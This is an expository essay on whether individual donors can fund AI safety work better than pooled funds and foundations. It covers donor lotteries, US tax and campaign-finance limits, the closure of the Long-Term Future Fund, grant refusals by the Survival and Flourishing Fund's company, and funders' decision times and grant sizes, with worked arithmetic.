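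So correlated judgment reduces the danger of the unilateralist's curse, but it also removes much of the benefit of having more funders, because donors who all copy Coefficient will repeat its mistakes.

This complicates the advice to ask other grantmakers. A donor who asks and then defers avoids some bad projects but no longer provides an independent judgment. Grantmakers have argued over what they should tell one another. One sensible position is to share evidence of misconduct, such as faked data, but to be much more reluctant to share opinions about an applicant's competence. Similarly, a donor can ask a funder what it found out before asking what it concluded.

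### Sharing the cost of research

Even a donor with good judgment needs time to choose a charity. If 100 donors have $5,000 each, they could each spend 20 hours choosing. Or they could enter a donor lottery, which pools the $500,000 and randomly picks one of them to direct all of it. The winner might then spend 200 hours on the decision.

| | Separate research | Donor lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 2,000 | 200 |
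| Expected hours per donor | 20 | 2 |
| Hours behind each decision | 20 | 200 |
| Expected money each donor directs | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If the donors value their time at $50 an hour, researching separately costs each of them $1,000, a fifth of the gift. The winner's 200 hours cost $10,000, or 2 percent of the pot. The winner can also do things that wouldn't be worthwhile with $5,000, such as inviting proposals, hiring a researcher or paying for a new organisation's first employee. Charities and experts will spend more time with someone who has $500,000 to give.

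Entrants don't need to agree with one another. Each has a 99 percent chance of losing control of $5,000 and a 1 percent chance of directing $495,000 of other people's money, so on average they gain as much control as they give up. An entrant should worry only if others might fund something harmful and could do so more effectively with a large sum. A lottery also removes the unilateralist's curse among its entrants, since one person, picked at random, decides. If the 20 donors in the earlier example gave only through a lottery, the chance of a harmful grant would fall from 64 to 5 percent.

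Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a practical version in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016). A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the account holder recommends grants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered his for the lottery. Eighteen people put in between $100 and $5,050 each, for a total of $45,650. A public random number generator run by the US government picked the winner in January 2017.

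Timothy Telleen-Lawton won the lottery with an 11 percent chance. According to *Donor lottery details*, he gave $21,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism to employ one person for a year. In his *Donor Lottery Debrief*, he credits the group with drawing a handful of valuable people into the movement. The debrief also covers Epidemic Forecasting, an early 2020 project that combined epidemic models with forecasting to inform decision makers. He heard about the project from a colleague and friend, so a lottery winner may still depend on personal contacts.

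Later winners approached the task differently. In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) documented his reasoning mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still needed money. Some readers praised this, but another worried that it would push future winners to behave like institutions and avoid grants they couldn't justify in writing. That reader guessed that winners could do 2 to 10 times as much good with projects that traditional funders wouldn't support. The winner of a $500,000 lottery in January 2019 planned to make grants in three or four phases. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* shows that careful research removed any advantage in speed, since the winner had reached only the second phase more than a year after the draw.

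Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, later took over the lotteries. Its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, and announces their end so that the organisation can concentrate on pledges. Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024), in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, set the last pot at $200,000. Twenty-one donors contributed $108,578, a backer guaranteed the rest, and an anonymous entrant won in January 2025. When someone asked that December about another round, Buonanno suggested that interested donors organise one themselves.

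Donor lotteries suit people who would otherwise give to well-known charities after a quick look, but they are much less suited to donors with special knowledge. A group with a $50,000 budget would probably prefer $10,000 for certain to a 10 percent chance of $100,000. A lottery run through a donor-advised fund also can't pay for political campaigns or informal help to a particular person, and entrants have to wait for the draw. Shulman recognised these limits but still thought many people giving under $100,000 a year would do better to pool their money this way. The gain depends on whether extra research leads to better choices, which in turn depends on how well anyone can judge a proposal in advance.

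### Giving to a pooled fund

A pooled fund saves donors even more work, because the same grantmakers decide every time. Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares it to an actively managed investment fund, and argues that the case for expert management is stronger in charity. Share prices reflect most of what is known about a company, so even a random pick does reasonably well. The best charity in a field can be at least ten times as good as a typical one, which leaves experts more room to help. A fund manager can also find out how much an organisation needs, pay when it needs the money and check how it spends it. The organisation gets steadier income and some advice.

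Longview (2025) adds that few individual donors know a charity's cash reserves, its monthly spending, who else is likely to give, or what its references say. A fund can also keep a project from stalling while donors wait for one another. Longview, which runs such funds, also claims that professional grantmakers can act quickly, since a fund with money in hand can decide within days.

Both organisations make exceptions. Giving What We Can exempts donors with substantial expertise, donors whose values no fund shares, and donors with access to opportunities that funds can't support, such as election campaigns. Longview makes similar exceptions and adds donors whose identity is useful to the grantee. Some European policy groups prefer European donors, and some right-leaning American groups seek right-leaning donors. Longview's example of an opportunity that grantmakers might miss is an acquaintance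 who could test a promising idea with $30,000. These exceptions cover most of the advantages that advocates claim for small donors. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many donors qualify, and donors are poor judges of whether they do.

Choosing a fund also requires some judgment. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the organisation had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and relied on it, but that the conclusion from that evaluation doesn't carry over to a successor with new managers. The organisation lists the new fund anyway, partly because it thinks specialised grantmakers are generally the best option in a field that moves quickly and where impact is hard to measure. It expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027, and until then the fund's donors are relying mostly on that general argument.

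Pooling also gives up control, which can be valuable in itself. Stein-Perlman would much rather have $300,000 of his own to give than advise a flexible, well-informed donor with the same amount. Someone with their own money can promise it immediately so that the project can go ahead, and then often find another donor to pay. An adviser has to write up the case, discuss it with the donor and wait.

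A fund that averages its donors' views can miss projects that only one donor rates highly. Suppose ten donors each have a different favourite project, which its supporter rates at 10 and the other nine rate at 2, for an average of 2.8. If everyone rates some conventional project at 4, a fund that follows the average gives all its money to that project, while the donors acting separately would fund their ten unusual favourites. If each favourite is worth 10 with probability *h* and nothing otherwise, and the conventional project is worth 4, separate giving does better on average when *h* is above 40 percent.

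In practice, fund managers mostly apply their own opinions rather than averaging their donors'. Their opinions may be better informed but are no more varied. A lottery preserves the variety of donors' opinions over many draws, though each draw uses only one person's knowledge. One compromise is many more small funds, each with different grantmakers and a recognisable point of view. Donors could then have professionals check grants without all relying on the same judgment, but somebody would have to find and pay the grantmakers, who are already scarce.

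## What funders say they cannot fund

A pooled fund saves its donors most of the work of giving, but neither pooled funds nor foundations can pay for everything a donor might want to support. Grantmakers have been fairly open about the good projects they have to leave to others.

In December 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team listed four kinds of work that suit individual donors, including people giving small amounts. He wrote in a personal capacity, and several senior colleagues had argued with him about it.

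- Some work achieves less if a major funder pays for all or most of it, because the organisation needs to be independent.
- Major funders can't find, assess or pay for some work in time, such as urgent events, one-person projects and career changes.
- The law limits how much any one donor can give to some work, such as a political campaign.
- Major funders have decided to stay out of some areas altogether, as Good Ventures did with several in 2024.

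He thought people who work in AI safety were especially well placed to fund such work, because they hear about projects early and can judge them. But his own example of a quick, solid and tax-deductible gift was Epoch AI, a well-known research group that publishes data on AI progress and has received funding from Coefficient Giving. He shared his opinions on campaigns and advocacy only in private, with people planning to give about $25,000 or more over the next couple of years, so a reader with $2,000 to give learned that political work suited individuals but not which work to support.

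In October 2025, Coefficient similarly admitted that it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, giving the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It also said it had made a mistake by being slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had funded some of that research in the meantime.

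Coefficient was recruiting donors, so it had a reason to emphasise the gaps. Its admission about technical research is easier to believe, since it is mildly embarrassing and Coefficient had already made it in an annual review. But a multi-donor fund filled the gap, not a small donor. The fund is run by a former BlackRock portfolio manager and has raised more than $30 million. The episode is good evidence for having several independent funders, but weaker evidence for having many small ones.

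### What the law allows

The legal limits are the easiest to check. Most large funders are American, and US law treats foundations, public charities and private citizens differently.

Donors can deduct gifts to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and in return these charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. A public charity, which usually raises its money from many donors, may do some lobbying. If it chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending, it can spend up to a fifth of its first $500,000 in annual expenses on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes lobbying by private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, so heavily that the tax is effectively a ban. A foundation can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as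 it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organisation, also called a social welfare group, can lobby without limit and do some campaign work, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible. The table shows roughly what each kind of donor can pay for.

| | Private foundation | Pooled fund at a public charity | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at a charity | Yes | Yes | Yes, deductible |
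| Research by a person with no institution | Under a selection procedure the IRS approved in advance | Yes, with records of the charitable purpose | Yes, not deductible |
| Lobbying by a 501(c)(4) group | No | Within the charity's own lobbying limit | Yes, not deductible |
| A candidate's campaign | No | No | Up to $3,500 per election, not deductible |

The Federal Election Commission limits what each person can give a federal candidate to $3,500 per election in 2025–26. Primaries and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 and a married couple could give $14,000. The same limit applies to billionaires such as Moskovitz, so raising $700,000 for a candidate this way takes at least 100 people.

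Very rich donors can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a group that campaigns without coordinating with the candidate. But a dollar given to the campaign usually buys more, because the candidate controls the money and because broadcasters must offer candidates, but not super PACs, their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election. Rich donors can also give the maximum to as many candidates as they like, since the Supreme Court struck down the overall limit in 2014.

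Campaign gifts are the clearest case of something an individual can do and a foundation can't. In the earlier formula, *q* is low because each donor has a separate contribution limit. Donors don't need special knowledge to have this advantage, because they can leave the choice of candidates entirely to someone better informed and still add money that nobody else could legally have given. Only US citizens and permanent residents can make these gifts, and they have to use their own money. It is illegal to reimburse someone else's campaign gift or to trade one for a gift to another cause.

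Small donors have less of an advantage in funding lobbying. Tax rules restrict Good Ventures because it is a foundation, but Tuna and Moskovitz can give unlimited amounts of their own money to a 501(c)(4) group. If such a group is short of money, the reason is more likely to be the lack of a tax deduction, Tuna and Moskovitz's preferences, or the group's wish for other supporters.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

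When small donors pool their money in a charity, they also take on the charity's legal and reputational limits. The best example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 at a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds, the part of CEA that runs its pooled funds, says the fund has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. Many went to individuals and new projects.

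In August 2026 the fund's managers stepped down and closed it. Its head gave several reasons. When the fund began, few others were making grants in AI safety, but by 2026 other funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The fund had relied on part-time grantmakers who mostly did research or ran organisations. CEA's grantmaking worked better with full-time staff, and he doubted that full-time grantmaking would give people the deep knowledge of the field that he valued. He also disagreed with Muehlhauser about the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the shortage of people who notice and act on important things that others have missed was worse than the shortage of time to evaluate applications.

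His last reason was legal and reputational risk. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but many of the grants that had excited him most also created the most legal risk for CEA. They went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, and some could also have damaged the reputation of CEA or effective altruism. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only what CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it.

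This is more convincing than most testimony about funders' limits, because he was closing a fund, not raising money for one. It also describes a loss that grant records can't show, since awkward projects that a manager stops considering leave no record of a rejection. Still, he had several other reasons to leave, and nobody knows how many good grants the fund missed this way. EA Funds may also reduce the problem, since the Transformative AI Fund can still make all of these kinds of grants and he understood that CEA was working on making them easier.

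EA Funds gave the successor fund a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. According to Manifund, about $0.9 million of the remaining $3.7 million went to the new fund. The other $2.8 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Its applicants don't need charity status, and grants can go to individuals, companies, 501(c)(4) groups and organisations outside the United States. Large donors can therefore get around some of the same limits by organising their giving differently. Small donors have less access to these arrangements, since Lightcone Commons looks for people who might give $50,000 in a round.

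Small donors also have fewer pooled funds to choose from than they did in 2024. The list from December of that year recommended four, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Another was the Emerging Challenges Fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Manifund reports that Longview is now closing that fund, and Longview's private funds are only for much larger donors. The third, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has no formal way to donate. The fourth, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, has posted no grants on its website since its managers announced it in 2023, though it contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons.

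Someone with $690 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund, which had published none of its grants by 1 November 2026. EA Funds argues that most individuals will do more good this way than by choosing projects themselves, because they tend to hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which least need more money. It concedes that some well-connected donors who know the field may find better projects than a fund. EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, so its concession deserves more weight than its recommendation.

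### Grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not make

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz and doesn't have to satisfy thousands of donors, but it still has limits, some of them formal. It can't recommend money for an independent researcher unless a charity acts as fiscal sponsor, hosting the project and handling its money. It can support charities in any country that the United States doesn't consider an adversary. For-profit companies normally have to be in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and companies elsewhere may have to accept stricter terms, such as a commitment to open-source development.

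A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), carries out the grants that SFF's evaluators recommend. In 2026, SFC declined to carry out some of them. In a September update quoted by Manifund, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC said it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

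The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains how SFC got outside advice on grants. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it carries out, and may refuse a grant when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It asked nine organisations to look at 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Evaluators were first told that the panel could approve or veto grants, but SFC later said this was wrong and that the opinions had only ever been advice.

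On 3 October, SFF also withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier. It said it had since learned of public statements by the grantee that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF had already paid the grantee a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that its regrantors approve between rounds, but its funders would not pay the rest of the money.

A private donor could have funded any of these projects without asking SFC. Whether that would be an advantage depends on the reason for the refusal. If a researcher only lacks a fiscal sponsor, the refusal is not evidence about the quality of the research, and an individual can pay for it. But SFC's other refusals were judgments about harm. A donor who funds those projects may be doing so only because they are more optimistic than the other funders who considered them, a problem known as the unilateralist's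 curse, and they have little chance of checking whether this is so. SFC usually tells its evaluators how many panel members were for and against a grant, but it shares each organisation's response only with its own staff and funders.

The panel could also be wrong. SFC chose organisations it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and it especially values advice from groups active in the same area as the proposed grant. Such groups know the subject, but they may share SFC's outlook and have their own reputations to protect. Five of the nine organisations haven't agreed to be named. SFC expects to refuse more grants if AI makes the world more chaotic, so outspoken projects may come to depend more on private donors.

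Some projects go without money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund simply because they go beyond what Tallinn was willing to pay for. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends these additional grants to other donors. These gaps are safer for a donor with little time, because evaluators have already looked at the work and liked it. They are also easier for other donors to find, which makes *q* higher.

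### Money without ties to AI companies

Some organisations need money from people who have no financial stake in their findings. METR, for example, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its findings can embarrass the company that made a model. If that company also pays METR, outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable result. Gifts from the company's employees raise a similar problem, because their shares may lose value if the result is bad. An evaluator could take the money and remain honest, but critics would find its work easier to dismiss.

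This matters more now that Anthropic has listed its shares. Much of the expected new money will come from people whose wealth depends on an AI company, and some groups won't accept it. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. Coefficient has also tried to keep its AI policy grants from depending on the value of companies that the policy would affect. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

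A retired schoolteacher with no AI shares has none of these conflicts. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described a real couple in a similar position, American citizens who are essentially retired, don't work for an AI company, and have money available now. They could give to METR without a conflict of interest and give the maximum to several candidates for Congress. Their tax rate is low, so they would lose little by making donations that aren't tax-deductible. The writer suggested that their best opportunities might be ten or more times as cost-effective as what institutions or AI company staff could fund in the following year.

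The list of advantages is sound, but the factor of ten is a guess. The true factor depends mostly on how much other independent money is available. An evaluator that needs $10 million a year would have to find 200 people giving $50,000 each, or more than 14,000 giving $690. It will also look for foundations without ties to the companies. If one of them would have filled the gap, the couple's gift mostly frees that foundation's money for other uses. The couple weren't excited about AI safety and preferred GiveWell's charities.

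Policy groups that want donors who share their politics or nationality have a related problem. Coefficient says these groups benefit from identifiable donors. A well-known conservative businessman who gives $100,000 can help a group get a hearing in Washington, but $500 from an unknown conservative can't do much for its image. Many such gifts together might help, since a group with thousands of supporters looks less like one billionaire's project. SFF tries to encourage wider support through matching pledges, in which its funders promise to match outside donations, for instance at two dollars to one. Its stated aims include more varied funding and greater independence for grantees.

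### What individuals do not escape

Giving directly can cost a donor a tax deduction. If the donor's marginal tax rate is *t*, a deductible gift of $1 costs the donor only 1 − *t*. For the same cost, a donor can give only 1 − *t* dollars to a project that isn't deductible, so that project has to do

1/(1 − *t*)

times as much good per dollar to be equally worthwhile. At a tax rate of 32 percent, it has to be about 1.5 times as good, and at 12 percent, about 1.14 times. This is a real cost, but a project three times as good as the alternative is still clearly better. Most Americans lose even less, because they take the standard deduction. Since 2026 they can deduct cash gifts to charity on top of it, but only up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a married couple.

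A donor can often still get the tax deduction by giving through a fiscal sponsor. But the sponsor is a charity and has to follow the rules for charities, so the donor gives up some of the freedom that made direct giving attractive.

Employers also restrict some donors. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a rule against investment firms buying influence over public pension funds. If certain employees give more than $350 to an official who helps choose a fund's managers, the firm can't earn fees from that fund for two years. The rule also applies when a state official runs for Congress. Many firms therefore require staff to get permission before making political gifts, so a donor in finance may have to pass up a campaign that an engineer could support.

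Small donors don't have to protect a foundation's reputation, but their giving can still affect their own. Campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and these records are public. A researcher who hopes to advise both parties may not want to appear in them. Direct gifts to a controversial person can also become known, and if the donor works in AI safety, their colleagues or employer may object.

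Individuals probably find conflicts of interest harder to avoid than foundations do. In reply to the December 2024 list, one commenter agreed that projects major funders can't support are worth a look, but warned that some of them are terrible. The commenter was also nervous about what happens in a community when people fund those they work and socialise with. A researcher who funds others may find it hard to refuse a friend, or to end support when a project goes badly. Others may start being friendly to the researcher because they want money.

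The list's author agreed that donors should heavily mark down any gift that creates or worsens such problems. He pointed out that a safety researcher can also use professional knowledge to fund a promising approach pursued by strangers. That avoids the conflict but gives up much of what a donor learns from personal contact, such as whether the applicant is honest, works hard and finishes things. In a foundation, a grantmaker who is a friend of the applicant can let a colleague decide. Private donors have no such colleague, but they can ask someone with no connection to the applicant to decide.

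## Grant records on speed and size

Speed and the ability to make very small grants are the easiest of the claimed advantages to check, because many funders publish how long they take and how much they give. Nobody collects the same figures for small donors, so the most anyone can measure is how fast those funders are. An individual can decide in an afternoon, but it is unclear how many do. The lottery winner had no committee to wait for, yet had reached only the second phase of research after more than a year.

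### How long applicants wait

Some institutions are as slow as advocates of direct giving claim. Coefficient Giving gives itself up to three months to answer applications to its open calls. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published the results 23 weeks later, on 30 September. But by November 2026 Manifund had listed several programmes that aim to answer within days or weeks. The table compares them and adds Astralis Foundation's joint call with Macroscopic, taken from *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

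| Programme | Grant size | Decision time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days | Measured average |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Days | Promise |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | About a week | Target |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Mostly $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days | Measured average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | 3 weeks for a first response | Target |
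| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | Estimate |
| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks | Target |
| Astralis and Macroscopic call | Mostly $100,000–$2m | Up to 8 weeks | Target |
| Coefficient's open calls | Varies | Up to 3 months | Target |
| SFF main round, 2026 | $549,000 on average | 23 weeks | Measured from deadline to results |

Most of these figures are promises, and funders often don't keep them. The Transformative AI Fund warns on its application form that responses are taking longer than usual. Schmidt Sciences closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and planned to decide in the summer, but by 1 November it hadn't announced any awards from either.

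Some applicants can wait much longer than a fund's measured response time. The Long-Term Future Fund reported a median response time of 29 days in 2023, but one applicant commented on the report that they had emailed twice over four months without an answer. The fund apologised for missing the emails. BlueDot's five-day figure is more reassuring because it is a mean, which long waits pull up. With a mean of five days, at most one applicant in ten can have waited 50 days or more.

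After deciding to make a grant, the institution still has to sign a contract and send the money, and few funders publish how long that takes.

The loss from a delay depends on the project. In the earlier illustration, a dollar delayed by a year buys 70 percent as much. At that rate, a five-day wait reduces a grant's value by about half a percent, an eight-week wait by about 5 percent, and SFF's 23-week wait by about 15 percent. These losses are small compared with the difference between a mediocre project and an excellent one, but the loss is much larger if the applicant takes another job while waiting.

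Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a stronger claim for speed. It cites a forecast, AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. Jesse Hoogland, who founded the research group Timaeus, says that early money from Manifund's regrantors let the group start months sooner. But a head start gained in 2026 must last until AI research is automated to matter at that point. And donors making small grants in 2026 are often competing with a programme that takes five days.

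### Grants of a few hundred dollars

Advocates also say that some grants are too small for institutions to bother with. The averages below are each funder's total divided by its number of grants.

| Funder | Period | Grants | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | To 1 November 2026 | 1,276 | $7,200 |
| grantmaking.ai | Summer 2026 | 33 | $30,300 |
| Manifund | January–October 2026 | About 167 | $42,000 |
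| SFF main round | 2026 | 115 | $549,000 |
| Coefficient | 2025 | 232 | $1.8m |

BlueDot has given away $9.15 million, almost all of it in 2026, through 1,276 grants that average about $7,200. A typical grant is probably well below that, because a few career grants can raise the average substantially. If 100 of the grants were career grants of $50,000 each, the rest would average about $3,500.

The programme started with even smaller grants. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 grants averaging about $650. Most went to people who had taken or helped teach BlueDot's courses, and they typically paid for computing power or access to AI models. So an institution now makes grants as small as the average gift to Longview's public fund.

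Large funders can reach very small projects by funding other organisations that support them. The smallest Coefficient grant that Manifund lists is $12,000, but Coefficient helps fund BlueDot and in September 2026 handed over its own programme for people changing careers. AI companies have also begun to cover some of the same costs. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download.

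These programmes raise *q*, the chance that someone else would have paid, for the kind of request that small donors might expect only they would fund. A researcher who needs $2,000 of computing power can fill in BlueDot's form in about 15 minutes, so a donor who pays that bill may mostly be saving BlueDot $2,000. The donor is more likely to add something if the researcher doesn't know about BlueDot or BlueDot has misjudged the project.

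### Forty people who can each approve a grant

SFF's main round is slow, but applicants can get Speculation Grants without waiting for it. Any of the roughly 40 regrantors, called Speculators, can approve a project alone. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began.

Applying for a Speculation Grant also enters a project in SFF's next main round, and projects that win one are guaranteed consideration. More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so at least one person had already decided to fund nearly every project in those rounds.

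SFF can repay Speculators from its main round when it later funds a project they chose. This rewards them for finding projects that others will want to support. Ordinary small donors have the opposite incentive, because their donation to such a project may only replace money that another funder would have given.

Like small donors, speculators can use personal knowledge and act quickly, but each has more to give than anyone in the small-donor range. They are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If all 40 considered a harmful project, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 87 percent.

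Small donors still have an advantage with applicants who can't meet SFF's rules, such as independent researchers without a fiscal sponsor, and with applicants who don't appeal to any of the 40. But donors can no longer assume that SFF always takes months to give money.

### One donor's million dollars

The grantmaking.ai round of summer 2026 tested whether a new group could make small grants quickly. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, provided $1 million, well above the small-donor range. Matt Brooks, who led the project, argued in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) that large institutions often struggle to assess grants of $5,000 to $50,000 at a reasonable cost. He wanted to go from application to decision in weeks.

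The round opened on 29 June. According to Brooks's *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), people who applied by 13 July would get priority, and the team aimed to make every decision by 28 July. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. There were three reviewers:

- Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research with a PhD in AI
- Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS
- Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and poker player who had given away more than $1.5 million of his own money

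Applications were mostly public, and anyone could comment on them. The team set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to regrant, and grantees promised short quarterly public updates. One reader worried that the first comments or famous names would sway reviewers. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for this round. If the reviewers did influence one another, having three of them was less of a safeguard than three independent reviews would have been.

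The round drew 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6 percent. The team screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no funding. The round closed in July, so the team seems to have roughly kept to its timetable.

A small donor could have used those endorsements to find projects that someone competent had already looked at. One reply under the launch post said there seemed to be more money than great applicants. That is hard to reconcile with 58 endorsed projects going unfunded, unless the reviewers thought many of them were good but not great. The opportunity may also have been brief, since other evaluators could soon consider the same projects through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

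The round also showed a limit of small grants. A volunteer wrote that $5,000 would be of little use to him because he needed enough to quit his full-time job. The team advised him to apply for the least he would need to quit. A donor with $5,000 can pay for computing or travel, but a salary usually takes several such donors or one larger one.

Brooks had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, the team said it had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle its plans. By 1 November it hadn't announced a second round. The first round is good evidence that a new group can distribute $1 million in about a month, but it is too early to tell whether the 33 projects were good choices.

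### What it costs to check a small grant

Checking a small grant can take as long as checking a large one, because little of the work depends on the grant's size. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describes a typical procedure. One person assesses the application and scores it from −5 to +5, then other fund managers read it and add their own scores. If the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3, further reviewers carry out due diligence.

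Suppose each review takes *h* hours at a cost of *w* dollars an hour, the funder accepts a share *a* of applications, and the average grant is *G* dollars. Reviewing then costs

*hw*/(*aG*)

per dollar granted. If the funder accepts everything, ten hours at $100 an hour cost $1,000, which is 20 percent of a $5,000 grant and 0.1 percent of a $1 million grant. Rejections make it more expensive. Ten hours on each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications would have cost $581,000, or 58 percent of the money it gave away.

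For a large funder, the bigger drawback of a small grant is that it takes staff time away from other work. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. If 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each moves about $8,000 per working hour. Spending ten hours on a $5,000 grant would then delay roughly $80,000 of other grants.

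Institutions must therefore check small grants less thoroughly. Even working full-time for four weeks, the three grantmaking.ai reviewers would have had about 50 minutes per application, and Kidd was also running an organisation. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2 percent of the money they direct, so a $5,000 grant earns them $100, enough for one hour at the rate above.

Grantmakers now use AI models for some of the reading. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes the first round of a fund for research on AI systems that accept correction. The grantmaker read more than 100 applications, judged about three quarters of them unpromising, and then had an AI model consider them one at a time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an SFF recommender says that they probably read no application in full and that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. SFF's 2026 round took 23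 weeks, but a long wait doesn't prove that anyone has checked a project carefully, because applications can spend much of that time in a queue.

A small donor can therefore be both fast and fairly careful. Ten hours of checking fits into a week of evenings. But if the donor could have spent those hours earning $100 an hour to give away, the checking costs $1,000 in forgone donations.

Checking projects is worthwhile only if the gift is large enough. In the earlier example, 30 percent of projects were good, a good one was worth 4 per dollar, and a random one was worth 1.2. If a donor approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, half the projects she funds will be good, and her portfolio will be worth 2 per dollar. But she has to review about 2.4 projects for each one she funds, which at ten hours each costs about $2,400. Counting her time, checking beats picking at random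 only if her gifts are larger than about $3,600. If she already knows the field and the people, and needs only one hour per project for the same accuracy, the threshold falls to about $360.

Donors who already know the relevant facts, for instance from working with the applicant, don't need to spend time on a review. Other donors either spend that time or skip the review. One individual who gave away about $5,700 in AI credits, not necessarily for safety work, had an AI model choose among 85 applicants. *I did my first ever grant last month* (kiankyars, 2026) explains that the first 33 applicants couldn't be contacted for follow-up because the form hadn't recorded their email addresses. Scott Alexander was more cautious in a larger grant programme that covers many causes. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that 42 of 654 applicants got money, and that some good ideas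 missed out because the programme couldn't examine them deeply enough.

### Where individuals are still faster

For an ordinary request under $20,000, an individual donor used to be months faster than the fastest institution but is now only about five days faster, which rarely matters much. Individuals are still weeks or months faster for projects that don't fit a fast programme, such as work outside its subjects or work it can't legally support. Fast programmes also aren't always available. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, and grantmaking.ai has run only one round.

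Same-day gifts matter when someone needs money before a hard deadline, such as for a flight to a meeting with officials or computing power for an experiment due that week. The sums are usually small, and the donor normally has to know the recipient already, because nobody can do much checking in an afternoon.

Individuals can also offer money to people who haven't asked for it. BlueDot requires an application, though only a short one. Coefficient's grantmakers do look for people to start organisations, and Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators recommend groups that haven't applied. Those grantmakers and evaluators are unlikely to notice a student who needs another $1,500 to finish a useful experiment but is too shy to apply anywhere, whereas a friend or supervisor might.

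Speed may be most valuable when a donor bridges a payment that another funder has approved but not yet sent. Suppose a foundation has approved $200,000 for two years of work but will take three months to pay. A donor lends the project $25,000 so it can start immediately. At 5 percent interest a year, tying up the money costs about $310, and a 5 percent chance of never getting it back adds an expected loss of $1,250. If the work loses 30 percent of its value with each year of delay, starting three months earlier is worth about $17,000. Once the loan is repaid, the donor can lend the same money to someone else.

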